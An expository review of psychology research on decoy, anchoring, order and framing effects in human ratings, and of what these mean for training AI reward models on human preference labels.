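# Context, order and framing effects in human ratings, and whether they make human judgment complex or only noisy

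## What would make a human verdict simple, complex or merely noisy?

A context effect is a systematic change in how people rate or choose something when only its surroundings change. Psychologists have documented such effects in shopping decisions, numerical estimates, medical choices and answers to surveys. The effects also matter to AI companies because they train and test their systems on large numbers of human ratings.

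Suppose that a rater scores AI responses from 1 to 10. She gives one response a 7 when it comes straight after a poor response, and on another day she gives the identical text a 5 when it comes after a good one. The gap could be chance: she might have given a 7 and a 5 even with the same neighbour both times. Her standard could also move with whatever she has just read, for every response alike. Or the neighbour could matter for this response and hardly at all for others. A simple equation keeps these possibilities apart:

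verdict = f(item, context) + noise

The verdict is the rating, label or choice a rater gives. The item is what the rater judges, which for an AI response includes the prompt it answers. Context is everything else present at the judgment, such as earlier items, other options, suggestions, wording and layout. Noise is the variation in verdicts that no recorded feature of the item or context predicts. If a dataset does not record the order in which a rater read the responses, an order effect can be mistaken for noise.

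A shift is a context effect that moves all items by the same amount, so f(item, context) = g(item) + h(context). For example, a poor response might add one point to the rating of whatever follows it. An interaction is a context effect whose size or direction depends on the item. A mediocre response might gain two points by following a poor one, while an excellent response gains nothing because it is already near the top of the scale. Within any one context, a shift doesn't change the ranking of items, but an interaction can reverse it.

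### Two meanings of "complex"

A rule can be complex because a learner needs many examples to pick it up (high sample complexity) or because it takes a long description to write down. Suppose a judge looks at 11 yes-or-no features of each item. If she adds up a weight for each feature, 12 numbers describe her rule, counting the 11 weights and a starting level. If every pair of features can also have a joint effect, the count rises to 67. If every combination of features has its own verdict, it reaches 2,048. A learner has to estimate each of those numbers from examples, so longer rules generally take more examples to learn.

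Noise is separate from complexity. A judge who adds up the features she considers and then adds a die roll follows a very short rule, even though nobody can predict her individual verdicts exactly.

The low-complexity thesis is that human verdicts follow a rule short enough to learn from few examples. This matters for anyone who trains a neural network to imitate human evaluators, because such networks tend to learn simple rules first. If the human rule is simple, a network should learn it early and from a modest dataset. If the human rule is intricate, the network may instead learn a simpler one, such as "longer answers are better", that agrees with people on most of the training items. The error would then show up only on items unlike those in training. Even a rule that is short in terms of features a person would name may be hard to state in terms of raw text.

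### Linear models of expert judges

The classic evidence for the thesis comes from psychologists who tried to write down the rules experts use. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out to predict experts' own judgments. The researcher collects a judge's ratings of many cases and the information, or cues, the judge had about each one, then uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces the ratings. The resulting equation can predict the ratings well without describing how the judge reached them.

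Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied the method to a task that looked unfavourable to it. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg represented each profile by 11 scale scores. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, had chosen the task because clinicians believed that these profiles had to be read as patterns, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. Yet weighted sums of the 11 scores correlated at .77 with the typical psychologist's ratings (roughly 59% of the variance) and at .89 with the average rating of all 29 (roughly 79%).

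Goldberg attributed much of the remainder to unreliability. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same clinician to rate the same profile differently on different days. He reported that ten years of research had shown that linear equations predict many judges' ratings with an accuracy close to the judges' own reliability. The jump from .77 to .89 is consistent with this explanation, since independent errors cancel in an average. But it is also consistent with each psychologist having an elaborate way of reading patterns that the others did not share, because averaging would hide that too.

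A weighted sum that predicts a judge's ratings as well as her own repeat ratings do can also miss part of her rule. If her two sets of ratings of the same cases correlate at .77, a model that used her exact rule would correlate at about .88 with either set (the square root of .77), because the model adds no error of its own. A weighted sum that reaches .77 would then capture about three quarters of the predictable variance in her ratings.

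Goldberg's data allow a more direct check on the remainder, through a formula known as the lens model equation:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the diagnoses, Rₛ how well another weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and G how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the sums leave unexplained. If the unexplained part of the ratings were pure noise, C would be close to zero. Goldberg found an average C of .08 for individual psychologists and .13 for their pooled ratings, so the unexplained part included a little valid use of patterns in the cues. This accounted for about .05 of the typical psychologist's accuracy of .28. A low C does not limit how complex the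 judgments could be, because a judge who followed an elaborate rule that did not help with the diagnosis could still have a C of zero.

The same study gives indirect evidence of how many examples it takes to model a judge. When Goldberg fitted each psychologist's equation to all 861 cases, the equations' predictions correlated with the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists' own ratings did, by .03 on average. When he fitted the equations to only 86 cases and tested them on the rest, the advantage was still .02. In one clinic's sample of 200 patients, he used as few as 33 cases, three for each weight, and the advantage fell from .05 to .01. These figures measure accuracy against the diagnoses, not agreement with the psychologists' ratings, but estimating the weights evidently did not take hundreds of cases.

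A weighted sum cannot represent a cue whose meaning depends on another cue, so researchers also looked for such dependence directly. They invented cases that combined the cues systematically, then split the variance in the verdicts between the cues taken singly and the cues taken jointly. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer did this in 1968 with radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists read signs jointly in many instances, but that this had only a slight influence overall.

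Slovic then gave two stockbrokers 128 invented companies, each described by 11 two-valued facts such as high or low dividend yield. Single facts accounted for 72% of the variance in one broker's recommendations and 80% in the other's. Statistically significant joint effects added 7% and 5%. Slovic did not take these small percentages as proof that joint effects were unimportant, because variance depends on the square of an effect. An effect a quarter as large as another accounts for only a sixteenth as much variance. When he compared the sizes of the effects without squaring them, joint effects made up 27% of the total for one broker and 19% for the other.

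Some of the joint effects were easy to interpret. One broker liked a high dividend when profit margins were falling, because it compensated for poor earnings, and disliked it when margins were rising, because a company with good prospects should be reinvesting the money. The two brokers' ratings correlated at only .32, although one had recruited the other as a man of similar approach. Short rules can therefore describe each person's ratings even when the rules differ between people.

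Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, showed why a good linear fit is weaker evidence than it looks that a judge is adding up cues. He programmed a computer to judge imaginary applicants by 11 known rules, using three cues with four levels each, and then analysed the decisions as if they came from a person whose rule was unknown. One rule multiplied the cues together, yet a weighted sum still correlated at .88 with its decisions. When more of each cue always makes an applicant better, most plausible rules rise and fall roughly with the sum. The fit was looser for rules that check cues one at a time, and a weighted sum fails as an approximation when one cue reverses the meaning of another. Rorer thought realistic examples of such reversals were very hard to find, though the broker's view of dividends is one.

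Two rules can agree on most cases but disagree on mixed ones. Rorer's example is an applicant with excellent marks on everything except one very low score. A committee that looks for weaknesses rejects this applicant, while one that counts strengths admits them. A model trained to imitate human verdicts that learned the wrong rule would look accurate until mixed cases became common.

*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the data that Goldberg used, reports that models which include the scatter of scores within a profile fit the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model does. This is evidence that clinicians do more than add up scores, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that their rule is short, because scatter is a simple summary of the same scores.

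Researchers have also used the approach well beyond clinics and brokerages. The published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 task environments from about five decades of research and finds fairly high accuracy on average. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier syntheses failed to correct properly for measurement error. Uncorrected error makes averages across such studies less trustworthy, and it matters here because it makes judges look less rule-governed than they are.

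A larger limitation is that these experiments provide almost no evidence about the effects of context. The judges received a fixed list of prepared cues in a fixed format, whereas someone who rates an essay or an AI response must first decide what to notice. Goldberg's psychologists also had to spread their ratings over the scale in set proportions within each batch of patients, so their ratings could not show whether they became stricter or more lenient overall from one batch to the next. The linear models are evidence that f is a fairly simple function of the item when the context is fixed.

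### Where context enters, and where the usual model omits it

Other experiments vary the surroundings that the judge studies held constant, and four kinds of effect recur in them. In the attraction effect, people choose option A more often when the choices include a decoy, an option clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than its rival B. In anchoring, people's judgment moves towards a number, label or suggestion they saw first. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explained this as people adjusting too little from a starting point. In a sequential effect, a rating depends on the items or ratings just before it. In a framing effect, the verdict changes with the wording or format of the same content, as when people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

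All four can arise in preference labelling, the practice of collecting people's comparisons or ratings of AI outputs to train or evaluate a model. In the standard procedure, as described in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), annotators indicate which response in each pair they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

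Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response A a single score s(A) and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a context that raises both by the same amount cancels out. The formula has no term for context, such as which response came first, what the annotator read a minute earlier or how the question was phrased.

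Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. A pair of scores gives only one preference rate, so it can't match both figures. If each order occurs equally often, the fitted model will predict 70%, and if A comes first in nine cases out of ten, it will predict 78%. A's lead is larger in the second dataset even though the responses are the same. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that when no set of scores can reproduce the preferences in the data, training finds the closest approximation that scores allow, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it.

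With more than two options, the same idea that each option has one score implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are present. This rule is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the attraction effect violates it.

### Three readings of a context effect

Context effects can be treated as noise for practical purposes only if different contexts push ratings in different directions. The rater's 7 and 5 could then be scatter around a stable opinion of about 6, which would average away with enough raters in enough different contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this for some cases. An annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it. But in the two datasets they examined, the inconsistency had a direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators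 reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement may have occurred because the inconsistent annotators also held different views.

Human judgment may also be a complicated function of the item. The unstable ratings would then result from a rule with many exceptions and dependencies, which short formulas approximate on ordinary items but get wrong on unusual ones. Rorer's simulations show that a linear model can fit fairly well even when the rule is this complicated. If human judgment does work this way, a model that imitates human evaluators needs far more examples, and recording the context will not help it much.

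The remaining possibility is that the rule is simple but depends on more than the item being rated. A rater who scores each response by its quality minus a fraction of the previous one's quality follows a two-term rule, and she looks erratic only to someone who has not recorded the previous response. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents a model of this sort for choices from a menu, in which each option can raise or lower the appeal of every other. For ten options, it has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 for a model that gives each option one score and 4,097 for a model that gives each possible menu its own pattern of choices. On this reading, the 7 and the 5 both come from one short rule, and a model can reproduce them only if its input includes the response the rater saw first.

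## Does an irrelevant third option change which of two is preferred?

The surest way to find out whether context belongs in the rule is to change only the context. This is easy with choices between products, because an experimenter can add a third product, leave the first two as they were, and see whether people change which of those two they prefer. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, did this with 153 business students, who chose within six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets. Two numbers described each option.

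One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Neither was better on both price and quality, so the choice depended on how much a person cared about quality. A third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40 would be worse than the first, which has the same price and a higher rating, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. The third beer is a decoy. Researchers call the option that is clearly better than the decoy the target, and the other option the competitor.

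Decoys changed how people chose between the other two options, even though only about 2% of choices went to the decoys. When students saw only two cars, 44% chose car A, but 66% chose it when they also saw a decoy that was worse than A. Across all six kinds of product, decoys raised the share of the option they were meant to favor by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

The gain depended on the decoy's position. The beers below illustrate the four positions, but the gains are averages across product types.

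| Option | Price | Quality | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Decoy with lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Decoy with much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with lower quality and a higher price | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Decoy with a higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |

Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. A decoy rated 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which might make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widens the range further, and it helped the target no more than the decoy rated 40 did. People might also compare the options in pairs, in which case the target easily beats the decoy but the competitor doesn't.

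The effect was much weaker when the same people made both choices. When 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspected that the students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

### Which rule of choice does a decoy break?

With C as the added option, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that:

P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

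Regularity is a weaker rule. It requires only that a new option does not raise the share of an old one:

P(A from {A, B, C}) ≤ P(A from {A, B})

The car choices broke both rules. A's share rose from 44% to 66%, and the odds of choosing A over B rose from about 0.8 to about 1.9. Any choices that break regularity also break independence, because A can gain share only if B loses some.

Adding an option can violate independence without violating regularity. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers order fish and half order steak. The restaurant adds a second, nearly identical steak, and the steak eaters split evenly between the two. Fish keeps its 50%, and each steak gets 25%. The odds of fish over the original steak have doubled, but no option has gained share. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Amos Tversky demonstrated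 it in the 1970s.

Each of these customers could have had a fixed preference for fish or for steak all along, so a failure of independence in pooled data does not prove that any individual's judgment depends on the menu. A failure of regularity is much stronger evidence. If everyone had a fixed ranking of all possible options, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. The same is true if the rankings vary randomly, as long as the variation does not depend on which options are present. Noise of that kind therefore cannot explain why a decoy raises the target's share.

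The attraction effect is also an interaction and not a shift, because the decoy favours one car over the other.

A third option can also change the preference between two others without being worse than either. The compromise effect is a preference for the middle of a range. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example in which one car costs $25,000 and travels 35 miles per gallon, and another costs $20,000 and travels 30. Adding a third car at $30,000 and 40 miles per gallon puts the first car in the middle and should raise its share relative to the second. Adding one at $15,000 and 25 miles per gallon instead should do the opposite.

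*Adding similar choices can change which products look like the middle option* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes six studies by Marissa Sharif, Elizabeth Webb and Sudeep Bhatia, with 9,377 participants. Clustering similar products at one end of a range made people more likely to pick a product from that end, which is the opposite of what the steak example would suggest.

### Numbers, pictures and words

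Dozens of experiments reproduced the attraction effect, but most described every option with two numbers, as Huber and colleagues had. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reported 19 studies with more realistic options, and none showed an attraction effect. People in these studies tasted drinks and jelly beans, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between an apple and an orange with a mouldy orange alongside.

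Some of the decoys seemed to hurt the options they resembled, which researchers call a repulsion effect. When half-strength grape Kool-Aid was offered alongside normal grape and normal cherry, the share of people who chose normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The share who chose Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52% when "Duck Fart Spring Water" was also offered, a statistically significant drop.

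Many of these studies were small. With 256 participants split into two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a single study could easily miss a 9-point gain in the target's share. All 19 studies are much less likely to have missed one, and in most of them the target's share stayed level or fell.

Frederick and colleagues also compared formats directly, using the same gambles in each. They offered 507 people a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is a lower chance of a smaller prize than the second gamble. When people read the chances as numbers, the decoy doubled the second gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When people saw the chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. In a similar experiment with 791 people, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers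 and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

Having people estimate the numbers themselves may not be enough to restore the effect. In another experiment with wheels, half of the 511 participants estimated the chances as percentages before they chose. Their estimates were close to the truth, but the decoy still had no detectable effect.

Verbal descriptions are closer to what raters of AI responses see. Frederick and colleagues reproduced the attraction effect when they repeated a 1987 experiment that had described each option's quality with both a number and a few words. When they kept only the words, the effect disappeared. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product and got only 11 reliable effects. That is more than the four or five expected by chance at a 5% significance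 threshold, but significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power if the effect were general. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied to these critics in 2014. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025), they said the effect is weaker when people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, don't notice that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. The last condition plausibly applies to mouldy fruit and a joke brand of water.

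*Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (Trendl, 2019) reports a harder test of this defence. In two experiments designed with Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett, people chose between real films. The researchers used a statistical analysis of text to find similar films and collected participants' own ratings of films. They concluded that the attraction effect does not extend to real-world choices. According to Rath and colleagues, these experiments met all the conditions in the 2014 reply, and the effect was still exactly zero.

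### Does the target gain share, or does the competitor only lose more?

Part of the dispute is about measurement. In the hotel study by Frederick and colleagues, the target's share fell slightly when the decoy was added, from 70% to 67%. But 13% of people chose the decoy and 20% chose the competitor, so among people who chose either the target or the competitor, the target's share rose from 70% to 77%. Independence failed because this relative share changed, but regularity held because the target's share of all choices did not rise.

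In *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, Cai and Pleskac (2023) separated effects on relative shares from effects on absolute shares. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects all had a robust influence on relative shares, but attraction and compromise had only a weak influence on absolute shares. The evidence against independence is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity, at least in the laboratory. They add that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one very specific way, and that leading models of choice make very different predictions for other arrangements.

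A gain in the target's relative share is still hard to reconcile with fixed rankings. If rankings were fixed, most people who chose the decoy should otherwise have chosen the target, because the two are similar. Adding the decoy would then lower the target's relative share.

Some published effects also depended on how researchers pooled their data. Many experiments use two menus of three options, and the target in one menu is the competitor in the other. Katsimpokis and colleagues imagine a participant who picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times from one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times from the other. The target's relative shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, so the decoys had no overall effect. Pooling all the choices gives the target 40 out of 75, or 53%, but this apparent effect arises only because the two menus have different totals. When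 Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published studies with 738 participants, using better measures of both relative and absolute share, at least a quarter of the results changed qualitatively.

### When is a decoy worse than only one of the options?

Rath and colleagues offer an explanation for why the effect appears only sometimes. Suppose people have to pick the largest of several rectangles. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, and the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, so both have an area of 50. A rectangle 10 wide and 4 high has the dimensions of a standard decoy, because it is as wide as the target but shorter, and wider than the competitor. But a person who judges overall area will see it as smaller than both, since its area is 40.

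A simple rule can produce the attraction effect or remove it, depending on how the decoy compares with the competitor. Under this rule, a person compares every pair of options, gives one point to the winner of each comparison and none for a tie, and chooses the option with the most points. If the decoy loses to the target but ties with the competitor, the target has one point and the competitor has none, so the attraction effect appears. If the decoy loses to both, they have one point each, and the effect disappears. Predicting which result will occur requires knowing all three options.

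Rath and colleagues tested the idea with 67 students who compared shapes two at a time. When the shapes were star-like, the decoys lost clearly to the target and much less clearly to the competitor. When they were rectangles, this difference was in the same direction but smaller. In later experiments, the researchers showed three shapes at once, arranged in a triangle. The stars produced an attraction effect. The rectangles produced no effect on average, although earlier experiments with rectangles in a triangle had found repulsion.

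Researchers had already been puzzled that rectangles in a row produced attraction while rectangles in a triangle produced the reverse, repulsion. The pairwise rule can fit these results if some comparisons count more than others, perhaps because people make them more often. If the decoy loses to both main options but the layout leads people to compare it mostly with the competitor, the competitor wins more comparisons, which produces repulsion. In their final experiment, Rath and colleagues varied the layout and found that its effect depended on how easily people could compare each pair.

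This is reasonable evidence that a short rule can produce choices that look erratic. The rule is less convincing as an account of ordinary judgment, because its weights give it extra freedom to fit results after the fact and because picking the largest shape is very different from choosing a film. It does predict that the effect should be zero where people think the worse film is worse than both of the others, and this can be tested.

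### Hurried choices and near-ties

A decoy can most easily change people's choices when they have little reason to prefer either of the main options. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) noted that nearly all experiments compare a target and a competitor of equal value. They introduced a design where the competitor could also be better or worse than the target, which tests whether the decoy still affects choices when the two differ in value.

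*Fast Then Slow*, by Crosetto and Gaudeul, reports later experiments that gave people an incentive to choose quickly and then let them revise. Participants tried to choose the option with the highest objective value. In the first few seconds they disproportionately chose the target, but they then changed their choices until the effect disappeared or became much smaller. It persisted only when the main options were equally good. People also avoided the middle option, the reverse of the compromise effect, and this tendency likewise grew and then faded.

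These results suggest that much of the attraction effect comes from a quick first comparison that people correct if they have the time and a reason to. The results apply most directly to tasks with a correct answer. A person comparing two essays may have no equivalent calculation to correct their first comparison with.

People also differ in how strongly they respond to a decoy. Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020), in *Attraction to similar options*, added decoys to pairs of gambles that each participant considered about equally good. Participants also judged whether the spacing in rows of dots had changed. Those who more readily noticed small gaps between groups of dots showed a stronger attraction effect. The researchers took this sensitivity as a sign that these participants grouped nearby objects together. The result held in a first experiment with 52 people and a replication with 102, before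 exclusions. A model meant to predict one person's choices may therefore need information about that person as well as the available options.

### Decoys among documents and AI responses

In preference labelling, people sometimes rank three or more AI responses to the same prompt. A developer can split a ranking of three into three pairwise comparisons and train a reward model on them. This treats each pair as if the labeller had judged it alone, which is safe only if the other responses did not affect the comparison. Suppose a poor third response raises the preference for A over B from 50% to 59%, about the average gain that Huber and colleagues found. A Bradley–Terry model would then score A 0.36 points higher than B, even though A is no better.

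In the closest test with human labellers, Eickhoff (2018, *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*) asked online workers to rank three human-written documents by relevance to a topic. Experts had already judged document A relevant and document B not relevant. The third document was either unrelated or a decoy, which resembled B but matched the topic less well. Workers ranked B most relevant 12% of the time when the third document was unrelated and 35% of the time when it was the decoy.

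That effect is much larger than most product experiments have found, and it occurred with ordinary text. It also occurred even though one document was supposed to be clearly better, which fits poorly with the finding that the effect survives only when people are nearly indifferent between the options. But the design allows another explanation. B and its decoy covered similar material, and seeing that material in two of the three documents may have persuaded workers that it was what the topic was about. Eickhoff also used a keyword-matching score to decide that the decoy was worse than B, so workers may not have seen it as worse. Because no group ranked A and B without a third document, the experiment cannot show whether the decoy broke regularity.

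Eickhoff then measured how often crowd labels agreed with the experts' labels. Agreement was 79% when workers judged one document at a time and 71% when they ranked three with a decoy present. Some of that gap could come from the change of task, since the ranking procedure counted only the top document as relevant. Agreement did not drop for one set of news topics, where it was 81% under both procedures.

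Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for the same effect in logs from three laboratory studies of web search, with 103 participants and 841 search sessions. They counted a search result as having a decoy if a similar but substantially less relevant result appeared within five places of it. They compared these results with similar ones that had no decoy, adjusting for the user, the task and the position on the page. Results with a decoy had higher odds of being clicked in all three datasets, by factors of about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4. They also had higher usefulness scores, by 0.14 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 for an unclicked result to 4.

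These figures are suggestive, but the decoys were not assigned at random. A result counted as having a decoy only if it was substantially more relevant than a neighbour, and the results it was compared with could differ from it by up to two grades of relevance. The regression did not adjust for relevance, so users may have clicked more often on results with decoys partly because those results were more relevant. Before the adjustments, click rates differed significantly in only one of the three datasets.

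Apparently no published experiment has had people rank AI responses with and without a decoy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a related test of choice blindness, in which experimenters swapped annotators' stated preferences and the annotators did not notice. This is evidence that preferences between AI responses can be weakly held, but the test used pairs, so it did not measure the effect of a third response. Researchers have tested AI judges more directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) checks whether an AI evaluator reverses its preference between two responses when the third one changes, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports attraction effects when language models choose between job candidates.

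The product experiments suggest that a third response would have a small effect in most rankings by human labellers. AI responses are free text, without a pair of numbers that makes one obviously worse than another. A labeller who forms an overall impression of each response will usually find a bad one worse than both others, in which case the pairwise rule predicts no attraction. The third response could also produce repulsion, for instance if a sloppy answer in the same style as A draws attention to A's faults.

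But some features of labelling make an attraction effect more likely. Two responses from the same model are often close in quality, and labellers may work quickly with little reason to revise. Eickhoff's workers also read free text, and they responded strongly to the third document. An attraction effect is most likely when a hurried labeller must choose between two good responses that take different approaches, and the third is a visibly flawed version of one of them, such as the same answer with a step missing.

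## Does a number or suggestion seen first shift the rating?

A number seen first, called an anchor, can shift a judgment even when it comes from a spinning wheel. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

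Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure the strength of the pull. Their anchoring index is the gap between two groups' estimates as a share of the gap between their anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if their estimates move by the full distance between them. For the United Nations question it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

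Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a calibration group make the same estimates without anchors. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that they were fairly extreme but not absurd. For the length of the Mississippi, the calibration group's median was 800 miles. The median was 300 among people who first considered 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who first considered 2,000 miles. The index is 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. The calibration group also allows each anchor's effect to be measured separately. The low anchor moved estimates 68% of the way from 800 to 70, and the high anchor 58% of the way from 800 to 2,000.

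Anchoring has replicated much more reliably than many other findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four of the estimation questions with more than 5,000 people in 36 groups. The effect was statistically significant in every group for every question. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two conditions' average estimates divided by the typical spread of answers within a condition. The index uses average estimates instead of medians.

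| Quantity | Low and high anchors | Average estimates | Index | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

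These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But Klein and colleagues changed the procedure by telling participants that each anchor was a true limit, for example that Chicago has more than 200,000 people. A participant could reasonably infer that the population was not far above 200,000, since people seldom mention a useless limit. Part of the gap may therefore be a sensible response to a misleading hint.

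### Adjustment, recall or a hint

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, that people adjust too little from a starting point, also covers cases where people produce the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

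If people stop at the first value that seems plausible, anchors should matter most for items with a wide range of plausible values. A rater who thinks an essay deserves somewhere between 4 and 8 would come down to 8 from an anchor of 10 and go up to 4 from an anchor of 1, but a rater who is sure it deserves a 6 would give it a 6 either way. Extra effort should also weaken the effect, so the finding that payments made no difference is some evidence against this explanation.

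In the 1990s, psychologists proposed another explanation, selective recall. A rater who considers whether an essay might deserve a 9 looks for reasons why it might, and its strengths are still on her mind when she chooses her own rating. If so, anchors should have the largest effects on items with evidence on both sides, such as a beautifully written essay with a weak argument. A high anchor should do little for an essay with no strengths to recall. Looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should reduce the effect, though simply trying harder might not.

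People may also take the anchor as information about the answer. This would explain why results are mixed when the number is plainly irrelevant. In one experiment, students offered more for goods such as wine if their social security numbers ended in high digits, and a Swedish replication found a similar effect. Two other replications rolled dice in front of participants to choose the anchor, and neither found an effect. But this can't fully explain anchoring, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants were influenced by a number they had watched a wheel produce.

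All three explanations imply that anchors should have less influence on people who know more. The results in the table fit this prediction if Americans have a better idea of the distance across their country than of its daily births. Klein and colleagues suggest that differences in knowledge may also explain why the effects varied between their groups. However, *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's, even though people presumably know more about their own.

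### Ratings after a predicted score

The simplest model of an anchored rating has one parameter, w, for the strength of the pull:

verdict = (1 − w) × unanchored rating + w × anchor

Suppose w is 0.4 and every rater sees the number 7 before rating. An essay that would have received a 4 now gets 5.2, and one that would have received an 8 gets 7.6. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, but the better essay still ranks higher. If each essay comes with its own suggested score, the ranking can change. Suppose essay A deserves a 6 and essay B a 7, but the suggested scores are 9 for A and 5 for B. The ratings become 7.2 for A and 6.2 for B.

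Online shops and streaming services often show people a predicted score of this second kind. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and seeing the system's predicted rating shifted their own ratings towards it. A number can therefore affect how much people say they liked something they have just seen, as well as their guesses about unknown facts such as the population of Chicago.

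Ratings moved roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters moved the prediction, as they would if w were constant. But the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so w depends partly on the source and not only on the rater. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* reports related experiments in which recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay.

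A recommender then uses these ratings to infer what people like. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, warn that anchored ratings contaminate the system's later inputs and give it an inaccurate view of users' preferences. If the system predicts a 9 for a film that a viewer would have given a 6, and w is 0.4, the viewer answers 7.2, so the prediction's error appears to be 1.8 points instead of 3.

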